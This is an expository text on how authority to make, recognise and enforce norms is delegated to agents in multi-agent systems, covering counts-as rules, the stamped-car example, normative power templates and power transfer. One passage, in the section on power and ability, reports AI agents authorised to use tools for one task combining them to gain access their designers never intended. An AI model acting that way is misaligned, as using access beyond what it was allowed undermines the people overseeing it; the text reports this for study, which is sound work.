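# Delegating norm-making and enforcement authority to autonomous agents in multi-agent systems

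## Norms, institutions and what it means to delegate authority over them

A multi-agent system is a collection of autonomous agents, mostly software and sometimes people, that pursue their own goals in a shared environment. Designers often govern such a system with norms, which are explicit rules about what agents must, may or must not do, and which agents are able to violate. Somebody has to write the norms, decide whether a particular act violated one, and penalize the offender. The centre (the designer, the operator or whichever authority is at the top) can do all of this work or give part of it to agents inside the system, called delegates, who then hold authority over other agents.

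### Why designers use rules that agents can break

A system can uphold a norm through regimentation or enforcement. *Regimentation* makes the forbidden action impossible, as when high gates in a metro station keep anyone without a ticket off the platform. *Enforcement* means detecting violations, judging them and applying sanctions. Many railways rely on it, letting anyone board but sending inspectors to fine passengers they catch without a ticket. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) traces the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who studied law and computer systems with the same logical tools. It adds that a constraint no agent could violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm.

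Regimentation seems preferable wherever a designer can achieve it, because it removes the need for inspection, but often it isn't possible. Noriega and colleagues give the example of commerce, where nobody can prevent a seller from keeping the buyer's money and shipping nothing. More generally, they argue that a designer can regiment only what happens inside the system. A bank can program its accounts so that no balance falls below zero. But customers write cheques outside the system, so the bank can only forbid and penalise writing one for more than the account holds.

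The agents may also belong to strangers. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system open when its members' internal workings are not public, the members need not share any overall measure of utility, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. An example is a market in which competing firms run their own buying and selling agents. The market's designer cannot repair a misbehaving agent, and can only specify what the agent ought to do and what happens if it does something else. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, quote a complaint from the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa that older specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, which left no place to state what should happen once it occurred.

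Some violations may even be desirable. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, take up cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's warning about the habit of building every norm into the software. Norms are general directives that can't be written to fit every case, and they sometimes conflict. An enforcer should therefore be free to let a violation pass when the circumstances differ from those the norm was made for and compliance wouldn't help the system. For example, a ticket inspector can excuse a passenger who boarded at a station where the ticket machine was broken, whereas an automatic gate would have kept that passenger out. This flexibility makes enforcement depend on somebody's judgement, so the centre has to decide who should exercise it.

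### Regulative, constitutive and procedural norms

Regulative norms are obligations, prohibitions or permissions, such as "a passenger must hold a valid ticket". Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C", such as "a travel card touched against the reader counts as a ticket on this line". This constitutive norm obliges nobody, but without one like it, the word "ticket" in the regulative norm would refer to nothing in particular. Procedural norms govern how office-holders do their work, such as "an inspector must hear the passenger's explanation before writing out a fine".

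Constitutive norms create institutional facts, which hold only because a normative system recognises them. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, and it matters for delegation because a violation is an institutional fact. A camera can record a man sitting in a carriage, and a database can show that he bought no ticket. But he has committed an offence and owes a fine only under the railway's rules, and in many systems only after someone with the authority to do so has declared it. Delegation of power, in the formal sense, gives an agent both the goal of establishing such a fact and an action that counts as establishing it.

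A normative system consists of the norms in force and the rules for changing and applying them. An institution is a normative system with an explicit record of its norms and a means of detecting violations, though usage of the term varies. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "institution" for the special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain the norms. In that usage, an institution can itself be an agent.

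Boella and colleagues define a *normative* multi-agent system as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and each normative system specifies "how and in which extent" they may change its rules. This definition builds on an earlier one by Jones and Carmo, who described a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms that they may at times violate. Boella and colleagues reject the earlier definition because it treats the agents as part of the normative system and leaves out their control over the norms.

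That last condition makes the question of delegation part of the field's definition. A designer answers it whether they let no agent change the rules or let every agent rewrite them. In 2008 Boella and colleagues described five levels of what they called norm autonomy. At the first, the designer imposes the norms and the system enforces them automatically. At the second, the system represents its norms explicitly, so agents can communicate and negotiate about them. Delegated norm-making begins at the third, where agents can add and remove norms by following the rules of the normative system. Boella and colleagues placed all systems that existed at the time on these three levels. They expected research to move on to a fourth, concerned with social reality, and perhaps one day to a fifth, at which norms create a new morality.

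### The legislator, the judge and the police officer

A centre can delegate one part of its authority over norms and keep the rest. Boella and Van der Torre (2004), in *Game specification in normative multiagent system*, borrow the separation of powers from political theory and distinguish four kinds of agent: legislators, judges, policemen and citizens. The norms bind the citizens, and a centre can delegate the jobs of the other three.

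In an online marketplace, a legislator makes norms, such as a three-day limit for shipping. A judge decides whether a parcel that shipped on the fourth day, after a courier strike, violated the norm. A police officer applies the sanction, for instance by withholding the seller's deposit. Either the judge or the police officer could watch for late parcels, but designers usually give this task to the police officer.

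The jobs go wrong in different ways, which is a reason to keep them separate. A bad norm binds every seller from the day it takes effect, while a bad judgement wrongs one seller, though it may do lasting harm if later judges copy it. If a police officer does nothing, the norms remain in force but have no practical effect. Discretion also varies by job and by norm. Noriega and colleagues distinguish norms whose sanctions apply automatically from norms whose sanctions depend on the enforcer's judgement.

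Real markets combine the jobs of making and enforcing norms in different ways. Noriega and colleagues point out that eBay both issues and enforces its marketplace's regulations. A buyer and a seller who draw up their own contract set the norms for their transaction, and they may name a third party to enforce the contract. Participants can also elect a governor that either enforces rules they have made jointly or makes and enforces rules on its own initiative. "Delegating governance" to an agent could mean any of these arrangements, which differ greatly in how much the agent can do.

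### Power, ability and permission

Handing over one of these jobs means granting a power, in a sense familiar to lawyers. Jones, Artikis and Pitt give everyday examples in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*. Some officials have the power to marry two people or to validate a will. Some can appoint others to roles, including roles that carry powers of their own, and some can create or modify laws. Anyone can say the words of a marriage service, but the words produce a marriage only when certain people say them while acting in certain roles.

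Artikis and Sergot distinguish this institutional power from the physical ability to perform an act and from permission to perform it. They illustrate the difference with a case that Jones and Sergot had taken from the logician David Makinson. A priest's superiors forbid him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up their children in the faith, but he marries them without the promise. The church may discipline him, but the marriage is valid under its own rules because he had the power and the ability to perform it, even though he lacked permission. Jones and Sergot added a variant in which the priest is too ill to conduct the service, so he has the power to marry the couple but not the ability. Conversely, a wedding guest may be able to read the whole service aloud perfectly, but this does not marry the couple because the guest lacks the power to do so.

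The distinction also applies to software. Artikis and Sergot specified NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods online, in four layers: what agents are physically able to do, what they have the institutional power to do, what they are permitted or obliged to do, and what sanctions follow if they do not comply. The layer of physical ability includes a rule that a consumer can send a payment order for price *P* only if the available balance *Av* is at least *P*. The agent's power and permissions belong to other layers, so a designer can change one layer without changing the others.

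A centre that delegates a power can forbid its abuse, which makes the abuse punishable, but only a limit on the power itself makes the abuse void. Suppose a marketplace empowers an agent to set shipping rules and forbids it to favour any seller. If the agent issues a biased rule anyway, the marketplace can punish the agent, but the rule is valid and binds the other sellers until someone with the power to repeal it does so.

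### Neighbouring cases that are not delegation

Many norms arise without any grant of authority. Boella and colleagues contrast a legal view, on which the normative system regulates behaviour from the top down, with an interactionist view, on which norms can be regularities of behaviour that emerge without an enforcement system. Agents conform because their goals happen to coincide, because they feel part of the group or because they share its values. When someone violates a norm, blame and exclusion are often enough. In one of their examples, troublemakers in an online game kept creating throwaway characters to swindle other players and disrupt their houses. Players grew suspicious of every newcomer and in effect formed gated communities. No one had been given the authority to decide that newcomers were suspect, so the game's operator had no such authority to withdraw.

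The line between habit and institution can blur over time. Boella and colleagues argue that as a community grows and opens up, it comes to need an explicit representation of its norms. Somebody then has to write the norms down, and in doing so will settle points that habit had left vague. If the community or the operator recognises one member's version as authoritative, the habit has become an institution and that member its legislator.

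Delegating an ordinary task gives the delegate no authority over norms. A business owner who hires an accountant to prepare a tax filing may be handing over difficult work that calls for a lot of judgement, but the accountant gets no say over what the tax rules are or whether another business has broken them. Noriega and colleagues use the same example to point out that the owner remains subject to the regulations on the filing and bears the consequences. A useful test is to ask whose position changes when the delegate acts. An agent is exercising authority if its decision makes another firm's parcel officially late and costs that firm its deposit, but it is only doing a task if it books a courier for its owner.

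### Where the question came from

Around 2003, researchers usually modelled a normative system as a single authority that imposed obligations and permissions on everyone else. The conference paper *Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) replaced that authority with a structure of several agents. Autonomous normative systems issue the norms and delegate monitoring and sanctioning to "defender agents", whose conduct they also monitor. The paper treats the arrangement as a game. An agent deciding whether to obey must predict what the defender will do, and the defender must predict what the authority above it will do.

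Artikis and Sergot fix NetBill's constraints at design time, rather than letting them change while the system runs, and list the advantages. Designers usually have more resources before launch than agents have afterwards. They can also change the environment to simplify the rules, for example by adding traffic lights to a grid on which robots move. And agents, or the firms that own them, can read the rules before deciding whether to join. These are good reasons to leave norm-making to a central authority, provided that it can foresee the conditions the system will face and its control extends to the whole system.

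On the open Web, neither condition can be assumed. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that agents there cross legal borders and nobody can control them all centrally. In their example, a patient registered at a clinic in one state asks for an early vaccination appointment in another because he cares for a vulnerable relative. Each state has its own eligibility rules, which can change at short notice when new virus variants appear, and someone has to check the patient's reading of the rules against those in force.

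Agents built on language models have revived the question because they can do more of this work. In older frameworks, a norm was usually a formula, and whoever wrote it had already made most of the judgments needed to apply it. Boella and colleagues noted in 2008 that human institutions empower certain people to decide whether a new thing falls under an old concept, such as whether a digital signature is a signature, and that the field did not yet have agents that played this role. A language-model agent can read a rule written in ordinary English, argue about whether a case falls under it, and draft an amendment. It does these things unevenly, and its designer cannot work out from a formula what it will decide. The grant of authority may be only a paragraph of instructions, which makes it easy to write but also easy to leave out which norms the agent has authority over, whom they bind and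 who can revoke that authority.

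## Delegating the power to recognise violations

*Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) discusses a driver who was fined although the car had a catalytic converter. The car met the standard for an "ecological" vehicle but lacked the official stamp certifying this. The fine makes sense only if a car gains the institutional status of "ecological" when an official stamps it. Under the simplest kind of constitutive norm, "a catalytic car counts as an ecological car", the converter alone would give the car that status, and the fine would be a mistake.

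Boella and van der Torre argue that many institutional facts come about through what they call delegation of power, in which agents acting on behalf of the normative system recognise which institutional facts follow from physical ones. This covers certificates and stamps, but it matters most for violations, because a violation is itself an institutional fact and must be recognised before it can be enforced against.

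Recognising a violation is always an institutional act, meaning that it takes effect only through the rules, whereas a sanction can be a physical act. If a tow-truck driver removes a legally parked car, the car is still gone. But a passer-by who correctly announces that a car is parked illegally has established nothing, because the rules attach no consequence to a passer-by's opinion. Some sanctions are institutional too, such as a fine, which creates a debt, or a suspension, which changes what a licence entitles its holder to do. A centre can therefore hire someone to tow cars without giving them any institutional power, but others can recognise violations only if the centre gives them the power to do so.

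### Goals, powers, mandates and permissions

The tow-truck driver illustrates what Boella and van der Torre call delegation of goals. The city wants certain cars off the street and passes that goal to a contractor, who needs a truck and a list of the cars but no institutional power.

Institutional empowerment is the reverse case, in which an agent has a power but the system has no goal that the agent use it. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language for writing norms that computers can execute. The paper gives the example of signing a purchase agreement, which creates an obligation to pay. The buyer and seller have the power to create this obligation, and a court will uphold their agreement, but the legal system had no goal that this buyer should buy anything.

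Delegation of power combines a power with a goal. The official's stamp counts as making a car ecological, and the system has the goal that cars meeting the standard become ecological. Without that goal, leaving a catalytic car unstamped would be no more a failure than leaving a contract unsigned. An official who lacked the power could not make the car ecological, even if they wanted to.

In a companion paper, *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre describe social entities as if they were agents with mental attitudes, and model obligations and permissions as the normative system's goals. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich use the same modelling device in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* to explain why powers exist. Roughly, one of their rules is that the system should desire an act if the act would enable someone to bring about a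 condition that the system desires, that does not yet hold, and that nobody can currently bring about. On this view, a city appoints a stamping official because it wants clean cars to have a certain status and has no other way to give it to them. This reason is provisional, since the appointment might have unwelcome effects that outweigh it. Sileno and colleagues leave the power to declare a violation for future work, and their formalism would need changing to handle it, because it does not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate performers of an act. For example, when two people can both bring about one person's marriage, the program forbids both from doing so, including the person getting married.

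A goal of the system is also weaker than a duty. Lawyers distinguish a *mandate*, which is a duty to act as somebody else has requested, from representation, which is the capacity to act in another's name. An estate agent may have authority to sell a house without having promised to sell it. Similarly, a city may have the goal that its official stamp every catalytic car, and may have given the official the power to do so, without any norm that obliges the official to use that power. If the city wants delay to be a violation, it has to add such a norm. Boella and van der Torre (2008), in *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*, classify norms that motivate officials to recognise violations as procedural norms.

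Permission is also separate from power. Pacheco and Santos (2004), in *Delegation in a Role-Based Organization*, study delegation as the transfer of obligations or permissions between agents acting in roles. According to Boella and van der Torre, Pacheco and Santos hold that whoever passes on an obligation must also pass on the permission to fulfil it. Otherwise, a garage inspector could be obliged to examine exhausts but forbidden to enter garages. Power can also exist without permission, as with the priest who conducted a forbidden but valid marriage. Sileno and colleagues point out that computer systems often lose this distinction. For example, the command that grants a privilege to a database user does not distinguish between being allowed to do something and being able to do it. A designer who relies on such commands can stop an official from stamping, but cannot express that a stamp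 was forbidden but is still valid.

### Three levels of abstraction

Boella and van der Torre relate their definition to older ones by distinguishing levels of abstraction. At the most abstract level, violations follow automatically from the facts. If a driver was obliged to do something and did not do it, there is a violation, and no one in the model has to decide that there is. Most formal work on norms makes this assumption, which is sensible for questions about what the norms require and also fits software that checks a condition every time an agent acts.

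At the middle level, the normative system acts as a single agent. A driver's failure is no longer automatically a violation, because the system must decide whether to count it as one. This lets a designer model leniency, limited resources and strategic enforcement. But the model treats the police, the courts and the vehicle office as though they shared one set of goals and never obstructed one another.

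At the most detailed level, named agents act for the system. One stamps cars, another reports violations and a third collects fines. Each has its own abilities and interests, so the system can have a goal that none of its agents pursues. The catalytic car is an example of this level, because the system's goal was for the car to be ecological, but the person who could have made it so did not act.

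A designer can use different levels for different parts of a system. Sileno and colleagues observe that digital markets mostly enforce their rules in advance, by allowing only transactions that meet certain conditions, but mostly recognise fraudulent schemes afterwards. Part of a scheme may take place outside the market's records, and each transaction in it may be acceptable on its own. The automatic level describes the advance checks well, but recognising fraud requires somebody to look at a pattern of behaviour and declare whether it was fraudulent. In a model that leaves this person out, every fraud is caught and nobody is wrongly accused.

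### The formal definition

Boella and van der Torre state their definition in input/output logic, a formalism that van der Torre developed with David Makinson for reasoning about norms. A rule *p → q* yields *q* as output when given *p* as input. The kind of output depends on what the rule is for, so the arrow does not mean "if *p* is true then *q* is true", as it would in ordinary logic. When *catalytic → ecological* is one of the system's goals, a catalytic car yields the goal that the car be ecological. When the same formula is a constitutive rule, a catalytic car counts as ecological. Inputs do not automatically reappear among the outputs. This suits constitutive norms, which Boella and van der Torre argue are not reflexive, meaning that a physical fact enters the institution only if some rule admits it.

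The formula for delegation of power is

*delegated(a, z, x, y | C)*

which says that in context *C*, agent *a* has the delegated power to have *x* recognised as the institutional fact *y* by doing *z*. It holds when two clauses hold:

- **Goal clause.** *C ∧ x → y* is among the system's goals. In context *C*, if *x* is the case, the system has the goal that *y* be an institutional fact.
- **Counts-as clause.** *C ∧ z → y* is among the constitutive rules. In context *C*, agent *a*'s action *z* counts as establishing *y*.

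For the car, *a* is the official, *z* is stamping, *x* is being catalytic and *y* is being ecological. The printed example needs no special context, so the goal is *catalytic → ecological* and the constitutive rule is *stamp → ecological*. Because the physical fact appears only in the goal and the official's action only in the constitutive rule, the formalism connects them only through the official's willingness to stamp the right cars.

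The most detailed definition of obligation builds on this one. Its core is that an agent is obliged to see to *x* in context *C*, under threat of sanction *s*, when the system has the goal *C → x* and some other agent *b* has the delegated power to recognise a failure as a violation *V*, written *delegated(b, z, ¬x, V | C)*. The system must also have the goal that *s* follow once *V* is an institutional fact, and the obliged agent must prefer to avoid *s*. The system can pursue a physical sanction by delegating a goal, but whoever imposes a fine also needs a power.

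Suppose that only ecological cars may drive in town, and that a patrol officer's report counts as establishing a violation. A catalytic car without a stamp drives into town. Under the goal *catalytic → ecological*, the system has the goal that this car be ecological. But the only constitutive rule that could make it ecological requires a stamp. The car is therefore not ecological, provided that anything the rules fail to establish is treated as false, an assumption Sileno and colleagues write explicitly into their program. The system now has the goal that the driver's trip count as a violation. The patrol officer files a report, which establishes the violation, and a fine follows.

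Every step after the missing stamp is correct, including the patrol officer's, but the driver still has a real grievance because the system failed to reach one of its own goals and fined the driver for it. A model that makes violations automatic cannot describe this case. If *catalytic → ecological* were a constitutive rule, there would have been no violation, and if the rule mentioned only stamps, with no goal behind it, there would have been no grievance.

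### Officials who never stamp, and officials who stamp anything

Because the two clauses have different inputs, they can give different answers about the same car.

| The car | Does the official stamp it? | Is it the system's goal that the car be ecological? | Is the car ecological under the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catalytic | No | Yes | No |
| Not catalytic | Yes | No | Yes |
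| Not catalytic | No | No | No |

The second row is omission. The official may be lazy, overworked or waiting for a bribe. The definition covers all of these cases because the goal is the system's, and the official may never have adopted it. Who the omission harms depends on what the delegate was supposed to recognise. A stamping official who does nothing turns innocent drivers into offenders, while a patrol officer who does nothing lets offenders go free. To detect both failures, a centre would need to count both wrongful accusations and undetected offences.

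Omission also raises the question of who may complain. In eFLINT, every duty links a duty holder to a claimant, who can claim the benefit of its fulfilment, and every power links the agent who performs it to a recipient, who receives its effects. A driver is the recipient of the official's power but not necessarily a claimant. If the official owes the duty to stamp cars to the city alone, the driver depends on the city to notice an omission. Making the drivers claimants would help expose omissions, because they know when the stamp hasn't arrived.

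The third row shows abuse, where the official stamps a car that has no catalytic converter. The car still becomes ecological, because the rule *stamp → ecological* contains no condition about the converter. The driver may go into town, and a patrol officer who knows the truth has no reason under the rules to report the trip. To punish the official, the city needs another agent with the power to recognise the wrongful stamping as a violation, and the car stays ecological in the meantime.

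The patrol officer's power has the same structure. If a report counts as establishing a violation whatever the car's status, the officer can establish a violation by reporting a properly stamped car. Falsely clearing someone and falsely convicting someone are the same kind of abuse, because in both cases the agent uses the counts-as clause when the goal clause gives no reason to.

### Powers without ability, and ability without power

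The table assumes that the official is able to stamp and that nobody else is. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) study what happens when such assumptions fail. They model the physical side of a process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as actions occur, and an action is possible only when the right tokens are present. They also keep a list of the powers and duties in force, and a set of rules updates this list after each action. They can then trace the configurations the process can reach and look for mismatches between power and ability.

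Marino and colleagues give the example of an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. The broker's power to sell remains in force after the sale, when there is nothing left to sell. If a creditor seizes the goods after the owner has instructed the broker to sell them, the broker still has a duty to sell goods that are gone. If the broker goes bankrupt before the sale, the power to sell lapses, but the broker can still hand the goods to a customer. Marino and colleagues call a position, such as a power or a duty, *grounded* if its holder can still, at some point, do at least one of the things it covers. They call a configuration *legitimate* if every action an agent can take at that moment is covered by a power that the agent holds. The leftover power and the impossible duty violate groundedness, and the bankrupt broker's ability to sell violates legitimacy.

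All three mismatches can affect an official who stamps cars. Having the power to stamp a model that no longer exists is mostly harmless. Having a duty to stamp without access to the vehicle register is worse, because it leads to omissions that no incentive can prevent. The most troublesome case is an official who no longer has the power to stamp cars but still has the stamp. Marino and colleagues are concerned with AI agents in particular. They cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to show that agents authorised to use tools for one task may combine the tools' effects to gain access that the designers never intended.

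In Marino and colleagues' model, the rules update the institutional state whoever performs the action, even if the dismissed official stamps the car. The list of powers serves only to judge afterwards whether the action was legitimate, and the model does not separately settle whether an act without power achieves its intended effect. Boella and van der Torre's counts-as clause does settle this, because *z* is an action of a particular agent who holds the power, so a stamp from anyone else does not make the car count as ecological. But the patrol officer at the roadside sees the stamp and not who applied it, so even under the unconditional rule *stamp → ecological*, somebody has to determine whether the stamp came from an agent with the power to apply it.

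### Could a stricter rule prevent abuse?

The obvious way to prevent abuse is to add the missing condition, so that the constitutive rule becomes *catalytic ∧ stamp → ecological*. The following test of this repair extends Boella and van der Torre's example, but the argument is not theirs. On paper the repair works, because stamping an ineligible car no longer makes it count as ecological, and the third row of the table changes from "yes" to "no". But somebody now has to determine whether the catalytic condition holds.

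If nobody determines whether a car is ecological, and its status depends only on what is under the bonnet, the model has gone back to the automatic level for this one condition. A driver who bought a non-ecological car in good faith, with a genuine stamp, unknowingly commits an offence on every trip into town. Under this stricter rule, the patrol officer must open the bonnet, because the stamp that was meant to settle the question for everyone is no longer reliable.

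Letting the official who does the stamping decide whether a car is catalytic gains nothing. In practice, the condition *catalytic* then means "the official finds that the car is catalytic", and an official willing to give a false stamp will also be willing to make a false finding.

The city could instead appoint a separate inspector. Suppose each of the two wrongly approves 5 per cent of ineligible cars and wrongly fails to approve 10 per cent of eligible ones, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both approvals cuts the share of ineligible cars that get through from 5 to 0.25 per cent, but raises the share of eligible cars left without the status from 10 to 19 per cent. Accepting either approval leaves out only 1 per cent of eligible cars but lets in almost 10 per cent of ineligible ones. The protection from requiring both largely disappears if the two collude or copy each other's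 work. The inspector's approval also needs its own constitutive rule, *inspection → certified catalytic*, which is open to the same abuse as the stamp was. Adding *catalytic* as a condition to that rule doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide whether the car is catalytic.

Replacing the inspector with a sensor may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. The rule then depends on the sensor's reading, so a false reading can make a dirty car count as ecological, and whoever installs and calibrates the sensors gains much of the inspector's power.

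A condition can hold whether or not anyone has checked it. In many legal systems, for example, a marriage is void if one spouse was already married, even if nobody at the ceremony knew. The stricter rule similarly lets a later reviewer declare that the car was never ecological. Under *stamp → ecological*, the reviewer can punish the official but must leave the car's status alone unless the city has given the reviewer a separate power to revoke it. But the declaration that the stricter rule allows is another act of recognition, which the reviewer can omit or abuse. The rule therefore moves the final decision from the official to the reviewer. As long as the chain of reviewers is finite, somebody's finding has to stand without a further check.

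*The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions*, an analysis from cognitive science, suggests that such a chain ends with the participants. It argues that institutional actions achieve their effects because participants recognise them and treat them as institutional. An official's stamp works because patrol officers wave stamped cars through. If they began to open bonnets regardless, the official's power would shrink without anyone amending a rule. In a software system, recognition depends on which record the other agents consult before they act. If every agent in a marketplace reads a seller's status from one database field, whoever can write to that field effectively decides who has committed a violation, even if the written norms give that power to somebody else.

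The choice of conditions therefore matters more than their number. A condition protects against abuse with few drawbacks if everyone affected can check it easily and get the same answer. A stamp might be valid only if it bears the current year and the signature of an official still in office, and a marketplace might accept a finding of late shipment only if the courier's timestamp falls after the deadline. These conditions limit the power itself, so a finding that violates them is void, and the other agents can see that it is. Adding "without good excuse" to the rule would leave every agent to judge the seller's excuse for itself, which is what the marketplace appointed a judge to avoid.

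## Delegating the power to create, change and transfer norms

An official who stamps cars decides whether one car meets a standard. Changing the standard takes a different power, one that lets its holder alter what other agents must, may or must not do. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld analysed such powers in law in the early twentieth century. Markovich (2019) explains that in Hohfeld's scheme, someone with a power can change legal positions, and someone with the opposite, a disability, cannot. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) calls duties and privileges static relations, because they directly specify what people must or may do, and calls powers dynamic relations, because using one changes the static ones.

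Logicians and legal theorists have formalised powers in detail, but according to Marino and colleagues, the frameworks for norm-governed agents still in active development remain focused on duties. *A Model of Normative Power* (Oren, Luck and Miles, 2010) focuses on power instead. It defines what an agent needs to create, change or delete norms, then extends the definition to agents that transfer these powers to one another.

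### Norms and powers as lists of parts

Oren, Luck and Miles write a norm as a list of five parts:

*⟨type, activation, condition, expiry, target⟩*

The type distinguishes obligations from permissions. The activation and expiry conditions determine when the norm starts and stops applying. The condition between them describes what the norm requires or allows, and the target is whoever the norm binds.

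For example, a university course might require students to submit a paper by 1 June. This norm is an obligation that activates when a student enrols, and its target is that student. Its condition could be "the student has submitted a paper, or it is not yet 1 June", and it could expire when the student submits. Putting the deadline in the condition makes lateness a violation. If the norm instead expired on 1 June, students could escape the obligation by waiting.

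A normative power is a list of four parts:

*⟨holder, context, norms removed, norms inserted⟩*

The holder is the agent or role that can use the power, and the context is the circumstances in which using it has an effect. When the holder uses the power in that context, it removes some norms from the normative system and adds others. eFLINT, the language for executable norms, describes institutional acts in a similar way. In an example from *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, a priest's act creates a valid marriage and terminates a marriage attempt. In the model of normative power, acts create and terminate norms.

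### Why the designer needs templates

The designer has to specify which norms the holder can remove and insert. Listing them one by one might work in a closed system with ten agents and three possible duties, but it fails in an open system, where the designer doesn't know who will join or what duties will make sense when they do. For example, the entry "Dana must write a paper on bridges" doesn't cover a student who enrols next year, or Dana if she would rather write about tunnels.

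Oren, Luck and Miles use norm templates, each of which covers a family of norms. A template subsumes a norm if the norm, compared with it part by part, is a special case of it. In their example, a professor has the power to oblige a student to write a paper but not to wash a car. The professor can then assign a paper on bridges or tunnels even if the designer anticipated neither topic.

"Special case" is difficult to define. Logical implication is an obvious test, but it is too permissive. Under this test, a norm's content is a special case of the template's content if the first implies the second. "Write a paper on bridges" passes because it implies "write a paper". But "write a paper and steal" also passes, because a conjunction implies each of its parts. The professor could therefore add any demand to the requirement to write a paper, and the resulting norm would still pass.

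To prevent this, Oren, Luck and Miles use a hierarchy of predicates, in which the designer declares which kinds of act are special cases of which others. The designer might place "write a survey paper" and "write a lab report" beneath "write a paper". Stealing is not beneath "write a paper", so the professor has no power to impose a duty to write a paper and steal, even though that duty logically implies the duty to write a paper, which the professor can impose.

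Whoever maintains the hierarchy controls how far every power that relies on it extends. If the university starts to accept annotated datasets in place of papers, professors cannot require them until somebody adds them to the hierarchy. A careless addition to the hierarchy widens many powers at once without anyone amending them. The hierarchy also restricts the kind of duty more readily than how burdensome it is. Unless the template limits length, a professor can demand a 300-page paper, since it still counts as a paper. A centre can add such limits through higher-order norms, which govern what norms another authority imposes.

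### Creating, deleting, modifying and derogating

The two lists of norms are enough to express the usual operations of a legislator.

| Operation | Norms removed | Norms inserted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | None | The new norm | The professor sets a paper |
| Deletion | The old norm | None | The professor cancels the paper |
| Modification | The old norm | Its replacement | The professor moves the whole class's deadline to 8 June |
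| Derogation | None, or the general norm | An exception, or narrower norms | The professor gives one sick student until 8 June |

Derogation limits a norm without repealing it for everyone. To extend the sick student's deadline, for example, the professor could replace the duty that binds the class with two duties, one binding the sick student with a deadline of 8 June and one binding everyone else with the old deadline. Alternatively, the professor could leave the duty alone and add a permission, lasting until 8 June, for the sick student to submit late. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos view permissions as derogations of this second kind, which temporarily prevent a violation.

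Both methods give the sick student an extra week, but they require different powers. Splitting the duty requires the power to remove it, and an assistant with that power could cancel the assignment for the whole class. Inserting a permission removes nothing, so a centre that wants an assistant only to grant extensions can leave the removal list empty and supply a template for permissions to submit late.

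### Two problems with the matching test

That arrangement is only as safe as the test that matches norms to templates, and the test has two faults. Oren, Luck and Miles do not raise either fault, so this analysis should not be attributed to them.

The second clause of the definition of subsumption, which compares activation conditions, contradicts a printed example about conditions joined by "and". An implementer has to choose which to follow, and the choice affects how much the delegate can do. Suppose a template covers duties that activate "when a student enrols". If adding a condition makes a norm more specific, the professor can issue a duty that activates "when a student enrols and chooses the seminar", which binds fewer students than the template allows. If dropping a condition makes a norm more specific, a professor whose template covers only students who enrol and choose the seminar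 can bind everyone who enrols. Delegates stay within the power they were granted only under the first rule. The contradiction looks like a slip that a correction would settle.

The expiry clause has a more serious fault, because there too an extra condition counts as making a norm more specific. A delegate whose template contains "expires when A" can therefore issue a norm that "expires when A and B". But a norm that expires only when both conditions hold can't end sooner than one that expires when A holds, and it may end much later. Suppose the assistant's template covers permissions that expire on 8 June, and the assistant issues one that expires once 8 June has arrived and the student has recovered. If the student never recovers, the permission never ends, and the assistant has in effect cancelled a duty without having the power to delete it.

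Adding conditions that must hold before a norm starts narrows the norm, but adding conditions that must hold before it expires extends it. Reversing the test for expiry fixes this by requiring the norm's expiry condition to hold whenever the template's does. A permission that expires "on 8 June or when the student recovers, whichever comes first" then passes, and the assistant's version fails. With the reversed test, no norm that a delegate inserts can outlast its template.

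### Powers over powers

A professor who can set papers may want a colleague to set them instead. Handing over this power requires a general power, which Oren, Luck and Miles introduce by letting the lists of what a power removes and inserts contain powers as well as norms. Marino and colleagues note that one power always comes from another. A delegate's power to set papers might come from a dean's power to appoint professors, which in turn comes from what the centre specified when it built the system.

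Oren, Luck and Miles forbid powers that refer to themselves. Without the ban, a designer could write a power whose use widened the power itself. Such a power would also be impossible to describe in full, because its description would have to include itself, and so on without end.

Transfer is the most important use of a general power, and it can mean either that the giver loses the transferred power or that the giver keeps it. Suppose Alice, a professor, holds a power *P* to set papers for a class and a general power *G* to transfer *P* to an assistant, such as Bob. In the first sense, using *G* removes *P* from Alice and gives it to Bob. In the second, Bob gains the same power and Alice keeps hers, so both can set papers.

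If Alice loses the power when she delegates it to Bob, only one person is responsible at a time, so it is easy to tell who set a bad assignment. But she can no longer correct it unless she has some other power over Bob or the norms he makes. If she keeps the power, she can correct Bob at once, but the two of them can give the same students incompatible duties. Neither arrangement is better in general. A professor who leaves the university should lose the power, whereas one who wants help during a busy term should probably keep it.

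The ban on self-reference also limits further delegation. *G* covers the transfer of *P* but cannot cover the transfer of *G* itself, so Bob cannot pass *P* on to Charlie merely because Alice passed it to him. He needs a general power of his own, which someone must grant him. If the centre creates no such power for assistants, Bob cannot delegate *P* any further.

The ban is less convenient when the giver is supposed to lose the power. After Alice uses *G* to transfer *P* to Bob, she still holds *G*, because *G* could not list itself among the powers it removes. If nothing checks whether she still holds *P*, she can use *G* again to insert a copy for Charlie. The designer can prevent this by making "Alice holds *P*" part of the context in which *G* works.

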